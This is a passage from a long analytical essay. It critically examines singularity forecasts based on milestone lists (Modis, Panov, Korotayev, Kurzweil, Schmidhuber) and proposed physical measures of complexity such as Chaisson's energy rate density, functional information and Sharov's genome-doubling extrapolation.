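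| Internet | AI | 28 |

Every gap in the study is shorter than the one before, so the last value of ΔC is the highest. The evidence for a turning point is that the last two gaps shrank less than usual. Until then, the gaps had shrunk by a factor of about 2.5 each time, and at that pace the last two would have been about 22 and 9 years. One more milestone between 1951 and 1995, such as the personal computer on Kurzweil's chart, would remove much of this evidence.

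Modis acknowledges that the decline he predicts follows from his choice of a logistic curve, which he defends with an analogy from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls as two plain layers turn into swirls and then into a uniform brown. Several physicists, including Sean Carroll and Murray Gell-Mann, have described this pattern. But a cup of coffee soon reaches equilibrium because it has no outside supply of energy, while the Earth receives sunlight and sends heat into space. Modis himself says the Sun has fuel for another 5 billion years. The analogy may show that complexity must fall eventually, but it gives no reason to expect the peak within the lifetime of people now alive.

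Modis's earlier predictions of ceilings are also a reason for caution. In 2012 he thought that Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. More than 90 percent of people in both places now use it. He had allowed for a second wave of growth after about a decade, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

### Panov's rates and Korotayev's hyperbola

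The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. In 2003 he plotted the rate of events, which is 1 divided by the gap between them, instead of the gap, so a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 events a year. A hyperbola is easier to recognise in a sharply rising rate than in a gap shrinking to zero. Panov's rate is the same number as Modis's ΔC with I set to 1, but Modis interprets it as the complexity that one milestone adds, and Panov as how often milestones occur.

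Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to Modis's dates, in the version that Kurzweil used, which leaves out the Big Bang. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. This gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century AD and one per century around 1829. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is 0.999. For the best exponential it is only 0.28.

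Korotayev reads the end date, 2029, as the approximate time when acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, not as a date by which he expects infinitely many milestones. He thinks the slowdown began some decades ago, mainly because world population followed a hyperbola of the same form until the early 1970s and then stopped following it. The slowdown may be real, but it doesn't appear in the milestones. The formula fits them because its acceleration continues through the last gap on the list.

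### What an evenly spaced list produces

Take five events that happened 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 thousand years before some reference date:

| Thousands of years before the reference date | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the next event, in thousands of years | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | unknown |
| Events per thousand years | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | unknown |
| Rate multiplied by the time left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | unknown |

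The rate is exactly 2 divided by the time left. This has the same form as Korotayev's formula and nearly the same constant, although it came from five dates with no events attached to them. Any list of events evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale gives a hyperbola, with the reference date as the singularity date. Only the constant depends on the spacing. If each event is r times closer to the reference date than the one before, the constant is r/(r − 1), which is 2 for halving, 1.5 when r is 3 and 1.11 when r is 10.

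The constant also depends on where in each gap the rate is placed. Korotayev uses the start, as the table does. Using the midpoint would change the table's constant to 1.5. He reports that for Panov's list, midpoints bring the constant closer to 1 than to 2. With rates placed at the start, his constant of 2.054 means that each event is about 51 percent as far from 2029 as the one before.

A hyperbola and an evenly spaced list therefore describe the same thing. We cannot tell from the fit whether the list has this spacing because great events really came faster and faster, or because people choose events in this pattern regardless of what happened.

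Modis's method makes the pattern more likely. He groups events into time buckets that get longer in proportion to their distance from the present, and he counts each group as one milestone. He can therefore merge two events 50 million years apart if they happened early enough, but keep two recent events separate when they are only 50 years apart.

### Why an R-squared of 0.999 is weak evidence

The rates in Modis's list range from one event in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Even large errors in the formula are small compared with that range. For example, the formula implies a gap of 102 million years after the first mammals, which appeared 210 million years ago, but the gap in the list is 71 million. After the first stone tools, the formula implies 1.1 million years and the list has 1.6 million.

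A high R-squared is also hard to avoid. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the age of the earlier one. If each gap were a random fraction of that age, between a tenth and the whole, R-squared would typically still exceed 0.98 over the same range of time.

The fit also doesn't determine the end date. Modis's dates give an R-squared of 0.9986 with the end date fixed at 2000 and 0.998 with it fixed at 2100. A shift of a hundred years is negligible next to a gap of a billion years, so only the last few gaps affect the end date. Korotayev notes that Panov calculated an end date of 2004 from his own list, but Korotayev's method gives 2027 for the same list.

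Korotayev was persuaded by the agreement between two independent lists, one by Modis in Geneva and the other by Panov in Moscow. He had serious doubts about both at first, and still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated the events. But the two lists had no source in common, and Panov worked mostly from Russian books and articles. Only one event, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both. Yet the curve fitted to Panov's list is 1.886/(2027 − t), with a tiny correction to the exponent, and its R-squared is 0.9991.

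The agreement rules out one man's taste as the source of the curve, but not a habit that both men share. If people in general pick events that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, both lists must give hyperbolas. The constants would also be similar, because the constant is between 1.5 and 2 whenever each gap is between a third and a half as long as the one before. The end dates agree largely because the recent gaps are similar. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, and the next comes in 1995 for Modis and in 1991 for Panov.

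Modis's two studies show how little the history affects the curve. In the first, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. The second reversed the order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 267,000. Modis finds the new results largely compatible with the old ones and counts this as a sign that they are robust, but it is at least as much a sign that the method would give a similar curve for a different past.

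### Memory and the moving end date

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Schmidhuber suggested why lists might have this spacing. He first made his own list, counting back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. He puts the start of modern humans' spread from Africa at 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64 and Greek democracy at 32. The halving continues down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He gives each date an error of not much more than 10 percent.

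The entries are loosely dated, however. The entry for eight lifetimes, which falls in 1400, includes the Mongol empire, guns, European printing and the Reformation. The Mongol empire was at its largest in the late 1200s, and the Reformation began in 1517.

Schmidhuber then warns that he may have picked out the patterns he hoped to find, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the year 2040. As a more general explanation, he proposes that people, and perhaps whole societies with their history books, may give equal amounts of memory to spans of time that double in length the further back they go. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period between four and eight. The remembered events would then be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale even if history had moved at a constant pace.

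In that case, people in any period should see history converging on their own time. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Western printing arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps between such events keep halving, their dates converge on 1540.

Printing and the discovery of the New World might have looked like separate turning points in 1525, but Modis, looking back from 2000, counts them as one milestone. He lists the transistor, the Internet and AI as three, which a historian in 2500 may merge into one "computer revolution". Most of the recent acceleration would then disappear.

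Kurzweil's chart measures time back from the present, so its end date moves. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that epoch-making inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid because it only shows that something has accelerated in the past. He wrote that a forecast needs ordinary years on the horizontal axis and an analysis of whether the trend will level off.

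Kurzweil was right that his "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't be extended into the future, but Drum had extended it only to the present, and the inventions implied by the trend had not appeared. Kurzweil's reply also means that the chart, despite its title, gives no date for the singularity.

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that on any plot of this kind, the end always appears to be now. Benjamin Franklin would have seen the same thing in 1800 had he lived that long, and so will people in 3006.

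Kelly's point holds for any chart that counts back from its own present, but Korotayev's formula has a fixed end date, so a test is possible. If history follows a hyperbola that ends in 2029, milestones were still arriving only about once a century in 1800, and an observer then who used today's standards would have found few recent ones. Modis's list has just one between 1500 and 1800. If the apparent acceleration comes from memory instead, lists written in 1800 should cluster near 1800. Old chronicles and universal histories could at least partly settle the matter. Adams's forecast is one real case, and his first end date was only twelve years away, but one case proves little, particularly as his other date was more than a century away.

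Modis raised the memory problem himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and whether fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

Modis now replies that people don't forget the greatest events, even over 700,000 years. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a great event. He also thinks people are unlikely to have missed a recent milestone, since they recognised the Internet and AI at once and foresaw nuclear energy.

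This answers the charge that old milestones are missing, but not the charge that there are too many recent ones. Ranking social media, which is part of the AI cluster, in the same class as writing, as people in 2025 do, is enough to bias the list even if nobody forgets the invention of writing. Modis also can't rely on the last six milestones without giving up most of the evidence, because a curve that depends on five centuries reveals little about a law that began with the first fires.

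### How the forecasts turned out

Some of these curves implied dates that have passed. In the table, the row for Korotayev's formula starts from the last milestone on the list, in 1995, and applies the formula to each gap in turn.

| Forecast | Milestones due by late 2026 | Next one due |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, limit of thought | 1921 or 2025 | none |
| Modis, exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021, then infinitely many | none |
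| Modis, first bell curve | none | 2033 |
| Schmidhuber, halving towards 2040 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Korotayev's formula, taken literally | about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026 | late 2027 |
| Modis, revised bell curve | none after AI in 2023 | 2050 to 2052 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) was the first to check his own forecasts. An exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008 (2009 in his earlier writing), 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. He took their absence as confirmation that there is no need for a singularity, and still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

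Modis then counted AI as a milestone in 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The exponential had implied a wait of 14 years and the bell curve 38, so the bell curve came closer. The infinite change that the exponential implied by about 2022 also did not happen. By Modis's count, his simple hyperbola has failed. This gives the bell curve little support, because any curve that rises more slowly than the hyperbola would have passed the same test.

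The bell-shaped curve was also unstable. A single new data point moved its forecast for the second milestone after the Internet from 2078 to about 2051.

Korotayev does not take his formula literally, and it does no better if one does. It implies four milestones between 1995 and late 2026, whereas Modis counts one. Adding up the rate continuously from 2000 gives a little over five. The total is higher because the formula assigns each rate to the start of a gap between milestones and then lets it rise before the next one.

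A more generous judge could find all four. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition, appeared in 2012. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and its first reasoning model in 2024, and there are many candidates for 2026. To belong on the list, each would have to be as important as the origin of complex cells or the invention of agriculture. Nobody has stated a rule for deciding this, so whether the forecast succeeds can depend on who judges it.

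Schmidhuber (2007), in a paper titled *2006*, expected that by the 2020 point in his first series, many computers would have much more raw computing power than a human brain. His second series, limited to breakthroughs in computing, put the next radical change in 2015. Both series use the same halving rule, so the predicted date shifts by five years depending on which list he chose.

### Who decides what counts

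For the 2025 study, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates, a physicist and an engineer each suggested one or two additions to his list. He kept Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list and a list he had drawn up with a colleague. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, about a fifth of the events in the study, after checking and editing them. The study ranks AI among the fourteen greatest turning points since fire, and Modis himself decided to treat it as a milestone.

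The choice of milestones also depends on where the list-maker lives. Panov's last entry, dated 1991, is the collapse of the Communist bloc together with the global spread of information. Modis's list includes the French and American revolutions but not the end of the Soviet Union.

A less obvious bias is that every list leads to us. The biological entries run from the first cells to complex cells, animals, mammals, primates, apes and finally humans. Each group lies within the one before, so it can't be older. A list of the house sparrow's ancestors would run from cells to animals, vertebrates, birds, songbirds and sparrows. It would also crowd towards the present, but that wouldn't show that evolution was speeding up. Modis admits that his universe is "anthropic", since he largely ignored whatever was happening elsewhere, and replies that the human point of view is in a way all that counts.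 That may be a reasonable way to write a history, but a general law of acceleration should also hold for branches that don't lead to humans.

A fairer test would set the rule for what counts as a milestone before anyone looked at the dates, and would use judges who didn't know what the dates were for. None of these studies did either. The alternative is to measure some physical quantity that exists in stars, cells and machines instead of choosing events.

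## Energy flow and functional information as measures of complexity

A physical quantity such as the Sun's energy output does not depend on who measures it, unlike a list of milestones, which reflects what its author thinks is important. It also has a unit, so people who disagree about a result can check each other's arithmetic. Two quantities apply, at least in principle, to stars, cells and machines. They are energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second, and functional information, which measures the rarity of arrangements that do a particular job.

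### Energy per gram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has argued since his book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) that complexity can be measured by energy rate density, the energy flowing through a system per second per gram. He divides by mass because ranking systems by total energy would put a galaxy far above a flower. His unit is the erg per second per gram, and 10,000 of these equal one watt per kilogram.

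In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, Chaisson (2011) divides the Sun's power of 4 × 10³³ erg per second by its mass of 2 × 10³³ grams and gets 2 erg per second per gram. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) does the same for a 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day. That adult uses 1.3 × 10⁹ erg per second (about 130 watts), or roughly 19,000 erg per second per gram. Per gram, a person uses energy almost 10,000 times as fast as the Sun, which is bright only because it is enormous.

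The first three columns below come from the 2011 article. The last column, calculated from them, gives the average doubling time since the row above.

| System | Origin, billions of years ago | Erg per second per gram | Doubling time, millions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 | – |
| Sun | 5 | 2 | 3,500 |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 75 | 190 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 | 280 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 | 460 |
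| Human society | 0 | 500,000 | 140 |

The human brain, at about 150,000, would come between animals and society. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) lowers the Milky Way's value to about 0.1 by including its dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds the galaxy together.

Chaisson plots each system at the time its kind first appeared, but most of the values come from systems that exist today. For example, he uses living animals because nobody can measure the metabolism of the first ones. His chart therefore mostly compares present-day systems whose kinds appeared at different times and does not follow complexity through time.

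The dates involve choices too. Three billion years is a reasonable age for photosynthesis in microbes, but land plants are less than 500 million years old. If he had used the date for land plants, plants would come slightly after animals, with about a fortieth of the animals' value.

### Which curve the values follow

Chaisson has described the curve in several ways. Chaisson (2004), in *Complexity*, sketched a hyperbola but left open whether complexity had risen linearly, exponentially or hyperbolically, though he judged the rise to be at least exponential in recent times. By 2012 he called the overall rise exponential and said the rise for people and machines together was faster than exponential. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems*, settles on "roughly exponentially" and suggests that the curve is probably the sum of countless S-curves. This suggestion predicts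 little, because such a sum can take almost any rising shape.

The values in the table fit neither an exponential nor a hyperbola. The doubling time falls steeply, rises twice and then falls again, so growth slowed between the young Earth and the first animals. Six loosely dated points can't establish that slowdown, but they don't show steady acceleration.

In human history, by contrast, the doubling time has shortened. Chaisson estimates 40,000 for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 300,000 for industrial societies two centuries ago and 2 million for people in the United States today. These figures imply doubling times of about 220,000, 6,200 and 73 years. The last one compares industrial societies in general with one of the world's heaviest energy users. Using today's world average of 500,000 instead would make it about 270 years, which is still far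 shorter than 6,200.

Chaisson plotted human societies and machines on a chart with two logarithmic axes and interpreted its straight lines as exponential growth. But straight lines on such a chart indicate hyperbolic growth, as they do in Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity". Chaisson considers the data too unreliable to show whether machines will overtake people.

### Where a system ends

The steep rise for human society depends on counting only the mass of the people. Chaisson includes the energy that flows through furnaces, engines and power stations, but leaves out the mass of buildings, roads and vehicles. He compares society to an ant colony, whose mass he takes to be that of the ants without their tunnels. The comparison is inexact because ants don't burn fuel in their tunnels.

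This choice determines the result. The world uses about 2.6 kilowatts per person, which for a 50-kilogram body gives the 500,000 in the table. Adding just a tonne of buildings and machines per person lowers the value to about 25,000, below the figure for animals.

The Earth's value is just as sensitive to the choice of mass. The table's value of about 75 comes from dividing the sunlight the Earth absorbs by the mass of the air and the top few tens of metres of ocean. Dividing by the mass of the whole planet instead gives about 0.0002, far less than the Milky Way's value.

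A computer's free energy rate density depends on whether one measures the chip or the whole machine. *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023) reports that Chaisson's 2001 book gives a Pentium II chip a value of 10¹¹, nearly 700,000 times that of the human brain. In 2012 Chaisson measured whole computers instead and got 280,000 for a MacBook laptop, less than twice the brain's value.

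### What raises the score

Solis, a physician writing in the *Journal of Big History*, argues that the case for energy rate density as a measure of complexity is circular. Doctors would not accept a new test for heart attacks if its own result were the only evidence of a heart attack. They would compare it with established tests, but Chaisson doesn't compare energy rate density with other measures of complexity, of which there are more than 40. Half of Chaisson's working definition of complexity is itself the rate at which energy flows through a system of given mass.

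Chaisson's treatment of galaxies illustrates the problem. He once wrote that our galaxy was as complex as the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest. He now dismisses that statement as a subjective impression and ranks galaxies below most stars, as their low values on his measure imply. He has other reasons for this ranking, such as the disorder left by collisions between galaxies. But a galaxy contains stars, planets and gas clouds, and Solis points out that people usually think a whole is at least as complex as its parts.

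Bacteria are a more serious difficulty. Solis takes these values from Chaisson's book:

| Organism | Erg per second per gram |
|---|---|
| *Azotobacter*, a soil bacterium | 10,000,000 |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 1,000,000 |
| Person riding a bicycle | about 100,000 |
| *Paramecium*, a single complex cell | 10,000 |
| Average plant | 900 |

Chaisson suggests that *Azotobacter* scores so high because it alternates between bursts of activity and long periods as a dormant spore. Solis replies that *E. coli* and *Paramecium* don't form spores. Some bacteria in poor surroundings use only about 1 erg per second per gram, less than the Sun, so bacteria alone span a wider range than Chaisson's whole table. Bacteria are also among the oldest forms of life. If Chaisson plotted active ones at the date of their origin, as he does with other systems, they would appear above human society near the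 start of life's history.

Stars also overlap with living things. By Chaisson's own figures, the Sun will reach about 120 as a red giant and about 2,000 near the end of its life, more than twice the average for plants.

The measure also penalises efficiency. Chaisson's theory concerns free energy, the energy that can do work, but Solis notes that the published values are for total energy, including what a system wastes as heat. If engineers halve the power a computer needs without changing its speed or weight, its score also halves.

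This effect appears in Chaisson's own figures. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 320,000, while the MacBook, which he considers about as capable as early supercomputers, scores 280,000. He suggests that rising energy rate density may underlie Moore's law, which he states as a doubling of the transistors on a chip roughly every 18 months. At that pace, the number of transistors would have grown more than a millionfold between the two machines, while the energy rate density fell slightly.

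Chaisson answered several of these objections in general terms before Solis wrote. In 2014 he argued that exceptions are normal, since evolution depends on variation, and that only the general trend matters. That is a fair answer when the exception is one unusual species of bird, but bacteria were the main form of life on Earth for well over a billion years, which makes them hard to dismiss as an exception. He also thinks that vanity makes people resist ranking machines above themselves, and that a jet aircraft may well be a hundred times as complex as a thinking mammal. That may be true, but his only evidence for the factor of a hundred is energy rate density itself.

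Chaisson's better argument for energy rate density is that the alternatives are worse. He considers entropy (roughly, disorder) and information too abstract and too hard to measure across such different systems. Judged by genome length, for instance, a lungfish would be about 40 times as complex as a human. Energy has an agreed definition, and instruments can measure it. Energy rate density is therefore a reliable measure of how fast a system uses energy relative to its mass, but that doesn't establish that it measures complexity.

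Solis expects that the measure may still rise on average from stars to simple cells to complex organisms, if someone collects enough examples. The idea behind it is also sound, since stars, organisms and cities all need a flow of energy to keep from running down, and living tissue typically needs far more per gram than the Sun does. But the size of the flow doesn't measure how much organisation it supports.

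Energy rate density is an even poorer measure of intelligence. In Chaisson's figures, a mouse's brain uses about 100,000 erg per second per gram and a human's about 150,000, and hearts and digestive tracts use similar amounts. Playing the violin takes 50,000 and cutting down trees 80,000. Chaisson says these values rise with the complexity of the activity, but they seem to rise with the size of the muscles used instead. He warns that energy rate density is a measure "not necessarily of intelligence".

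### How functional information works

Functional information starts from a job and asks what fraction of the possible arrangements can do it. The biologist Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced the idea. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a group that includes the mineralogist Robert Hazen, use it as the basis for a proposed law of nature. The formula is

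I = −log₂ F

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a chosen function at least as well as some chosen standard. The result is in bits.

Suppose one RNA molecule in 10¹¹ can bind to a target. Then the fraction F is 10⁻¹¹, and the functional information I is 11 × log₂ 10, or about 36.5 bits. Finding such a molecule in one random draw is about as unlikely as tossing 36 or 37 heads in a row. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit. If a stricter standard of binding leaves one molecule in 10¹², the functional information rises to about 39.9 bits.

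The value ranges from zero, when every configuration meets the standard, to a maximum when only one does. RNA has four letters, so a molecule 40 letters long has 4⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible sequences, and the maximum is 80 bits. In the example above, about 12 trillion of those sequences would bind to the target.

Functional information avoids some of the faults of energy rate density. A machine's score doesn't fall because it saves energy, nor does a dying star's rise merely because it burns faster. The measure also comes closer to what people usually mean by organisation, because it is high only when most other arrangements of the same parts would fail to perform the function.

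Functional information is defined only for a chosen function. An enzyme has high functional information for the reaction it speeds up and little or none for most others. Wong and colleagues argue that this does not make the measure subjective, because one can specify the function and the surroundings objectively. That is true of any single value, but comparing a bacterium with a brain requires someone to choose a function common to both.

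Survival, which might seem the natural function to measure, is many functions. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's argument that if one system can survive situations A, B and C and another can survive C, D and E, neither ranks above the other, but both rank below a system that can survive all five. On this view, functional complexity can increase without putting everything in the universe on the single scale that a growth curve from atoms to machines would need.

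The other limitation is practical, because finding F requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, or at least a fair sample of them. Chemists can test large pools of random RNA, but nobody can survey all possible bacteria. Wong and colleagues concede that the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when researchers know one arrangement that works, they generally can't tell how many others would work just as well, and every one they overlook makes the functional information seem higher than it is.

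Both limitations apply to intelligence. A program that plays chess well has high functional information for chess and probably none for translation. To measure its intelligence in bits, someone would have to choose a set of tasks, decide how much each counts, and estimate what fraction of all possible programs would do at least as well.

### The proposed law

Wong and colleagues propose that the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend this to apply to nonliving systems too, such as minerals. There were only about 20 kinds of mineral among the oldest in the cosmos, while mineralogists have catalogued more than 5,900 on Earth. Heat, pressure, water and eventually living things produced new arrangements of atoms, and the stable ones lasted.

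In this scheme, selection takes three forms. Some things last because they are stable, like a crystal. Others last because they are processes that keep themselves going, like a fire that ignites the wood around it. Finally, systems that can develop new functions have an advantage, since a new function may open up a new energy source or place to live.

An earlier paper, *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000), made a similar argument for genomes alone. It held that natural selection increases the information a DNA sequence stores about its environment, measured roughly by the number of functional base pairs. It also reported that the biologist Daniel McShea could conclude only that "something may be increasing" after looking for trends in the structure and function of organisms.

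The proposed law is close to a truism. If selection keeps the arrangements that work better, the surviving arrangements will work better, and fewer of the possible ones will match them. The claim that one quantity usefully describes atomic nuclei, minerals and life is more substantial. Testing it would require calculating the quantity, in bits, for the same system at several dates, which nobody can yet do for most systems.

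Later writers have mostly applied the idea to new subjects. *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024) argues that selection acts on the whole tumour as well as on its competing cells. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) extends the approach to ageing, but warns that the word "function" may mislead there. The warning is apt, because an arrangement of cells that persists well can still harm the patient.

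*Biological arrow of time* (2024) tries to explain the law through the theory of computation, as one result of systems expanding the range of problems they can handle. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, lists the law among the principles of biology and cites the growth of metabolic networks, specialised cells and cognition as signs of it. These are plausible examples of increasing function, but not measurements of it.

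Even if the law is true, it predicts only that functional information will increase, not how fast. Wong and colleagues expect evolution to slow when the environment hardly changes and to be interrupted by mass extinctions, and they expect mineral evolution to nearly stop when a planet freezes. With a fixed function and a fixed set of possibilities, functional information must level off, as it would at 80 bits for the RNA molecule. Further growth requires new functions or a larger set of possibilities, and the law doesn't determine how often those appear.

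A larger set of possible sequences can also raise functional information without improving performance. If the RNA molecule gains a letter while the number of working sequences stays the same, its functional information rises by 2 bits, although binding does not improve.

Measuring functional information in bits also doesn't settle whether growth is exponential. If a system steadily gains one bit every million years, its functional information grows linearly, but the odds against finding such an arrangement by chance double every million years.

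## Growth of genomes and brains in the history of life

Nobody can yet calculate the functional information of a whole organism, but biologists can estimate how much of its DNA is functional. The length of that DNA, measured in base pairs, is a rough substitute. Fossil skulls of mammals and birds provide a second record, brain size, because the brains of these animals nearly fill the skull.

### Five genomes on a straight line

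The best-known attempt to measure the growth of genomes, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006), uses five data points, one for each of five groups of organisms. Sharov counted only functional, non-redundant DNA, a measure he took from the physicist Chris Adami. Nobody has the DNA of the first fish or the first bacteria, so he used living species to represent each group.

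Sharov then estimated the functional share of each genome. About 5 percent of mammalian DNA is nearly the same from species to species, which suggests that it has a function. Other stretches contain no transposons (pieces of DNA that insert themselves in new places), probably because an insertion there would be harmful. These stretches make up 12 to 20 percent of the genome, depending on the minimum length counted, and Sharov used 15 percent for mammals. For the fugu, a pufferfish, he used the third of the genome that genes occupy, and for the roundworm *C. elegans* he used 75 percent. For the first simple cells and the first complex ones, he used the smallest genomes known in each group.

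The last column of this table is calculated from the two before it.

| Group | Living representative | Origin, billions of years ago | Functional DNA, millions of base pairs | Doubling time since the row above, millions of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and archaea | *Mycoplasma*, *Nanoarchaeum* | 3.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Complex cells | *Encephalitozoon* | 2.05 | 2.9 | 570 |
| Worms | *C. elegans* | 1 | 73 | 230 |
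| Fish | Fugu | 0.5 | 133 | 570 |
| Mammals | Human, mouse, rat | 0.1 | 480 | 220 |

On a logarithmic axis, a straight line fits these points with an R-squared of 0.97. Its slope means that functional DNA grew 7.8-fold every billion years, or doubled every 338 million years. Sharov and Gordon later gave a doubling time of 376 million years for the same trend, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. With that doubling time, the line would start from a single base pair 10.8 billion years ago, not 9.7 billion as they state. The discrepancy is only about a tenth and doesn't affect the arguments below.

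As with the milestone lists, the high R-squared hides a lot of variation. The separate doubling times range from 220 to 570 million years and show neither a steady pace nor steady acceleration.

Sharov had theoretical reasons to expect exponential growth. A gene that makes copying more accurate protects every other gene, including genes that arise later. New genes usually begin as spare copies of old ones, so a longer genome has more raw material for them. Larger genomes also support more kinds of cells and chemical reactions, in which new genes can be useful. If each of these effects is proportional to the amount of DNA already there, the genome's doubling time stays constant.

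### A starting date before the Earth

Growing from one base pair to the mammalian figure of 480 million takes about 29 doublings. At 338 million years each, these would take 9.7 billion years, more than twice the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years. Sharov varied his two oldest points within their likely errors and got starting dates between 7 and 13 billion years ago, all before the Earth formed. He and Gordon concluded that life began elsewhere and that bacterial spores reached the young Earth from space.

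If life began on Earth, its genome did not grow at a steady exponential rate. Sharov notes that functional DNA would have grown by five orders of magnitude in the first few hundred million years and by only three in the 3.5 billion years since. He finds such a slowdown hard to believe. But most specialists in the origin of life, he acknowledges, reject the idea that it came from space, so they must accept a fast start of some kind.

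Growing from one base pair to half a million takes about 19 doublings. If that took 500 million years, each doubling took about 26 million years, and growth afterward slowed to about a thirteenth of that pace. The fastest growth would then have come first, as in the cruder figures from *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life*.

A more recent paper, *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, makes the problem worse. It dates the ancestor of all present-day life to about 4.2 billion years ago and gives it a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs. That genome is five times the size Sharov gives for the first simple cells, and the date is 700 million years earlier. If this ancestor replaces the first point in the table, the best-fitting straight line starts about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang. This date is very uncertain because the line is fitted to only five points,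 but it shows that a constant growth rate is hard to reconcile with a complex early cell.

Sharov and Gordon reply that early evolution should have been slower than later evolution. The first living things could not copy themselves accurately or make their own building blocks, so most changes would have failed. *Coenzyme Autocatalytic Network on the Surface of Oil Microspheres* develops this idea and allows more than a billion years for a stage before nucleic acids. Such a stage is possible, but the pace of evolution during it is an assumption, because nobody has observed any organism from that stage.

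Sharov and Gordon's own figures for Chinese writing show how far wrong such an extrapolation can go. There were about 2,500 characters about 3,200 years ago, and there are about 47,000 today. Extending that trend back to a single character would date the first one to about 12,000 years ago, more than twice the age of the oldest known writing. Scribes evidently invented characters much faster at first.

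### Objections from the reviewers

In a reviewer's report printed with Sharov's article, Eugene Koonin, a specialist in genome evolution, objected that the line joins simple cells and complex organisms, which he considered too different to combine. For the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of life on Earth, every organism was a simple cell, and there is no evidence that the largest genomes grew during that time. Koonin saw a burst of growth at the start, then a long standstill, then a second burst with the first complex cells. He thought an exponential might still describe complex organisms alone.

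Sharov answered that if the genomes of simple cells always grew more slowly, life is even older than his line suggests. This assumes that growth was no faster before the first cells than after them, which is the point in dispute. He also argued that cells can improve internally during long periods without visible change, because selection keeps making old functions more reliable. That may well happen, but it doesn't show that functional DNA lengthened at a steady rate.

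Adami, whose measure Sharov had borrowed, called the article "an example of how not to analyze data". He said that four of his own marathon times fell on a straight line, but that it would be foolish to use them to predict when he would break the sound barrier. He also thought that life must have begun with a genome of some minimum length, so he saw no reason to extend the genome trend back to one base pair. Sharov replied that a lineage improving in small steps would beat one that depended on a huge lucky leap.

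Sharov's choice of species is a further difficulty. He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates and he wanted the "best performing" groups. This is a reasonable way to follow the groups whose genomes grew fastest, but a record for genome size can only rise or stay level, so we learn little from the line's upward direction. At the early end of the line, he instead chose the smallest genomes. He meant this to be cautious, because it makes life's starting date more recent, but it also makes growth look faster. The largest bacterial genome he knew of had 13 million base pairs, 26 times the figure he used.

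Those smallest genomes also belong to parasites, which often lose genes that their hosts make unnecessary. Sharov admits this possibility. Gene loss is common in other organisms too. *Exploring metazoan evolution through dynamic and holistic changes in protein families* compared animals by their protein domains, the reusable sections that make up proteins. Every present-day lineage in the comparison had lost more domains than it had gained, including the human lineage, which gained 39 and lost 42. But more than half of the lineages had more protein families than before, because old domains had combined in new ways. Whether complexity rose or fell in these animals therefore depends on whether one counts domains or families.

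### Better statistics and more genomes

Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, criticized the statistics. Errors in the dates of the five groups flatten the fitted line, so it reaches one base pair further back in time. They estimated a typical dating error of 500 million years and multiplied the slope by 1.14 to correct for it. The best estimate of the starting date moved from about 9.5 to 8.5 billion years ago, and the 95 percent range around the line widened enough to include the age of the Earth.

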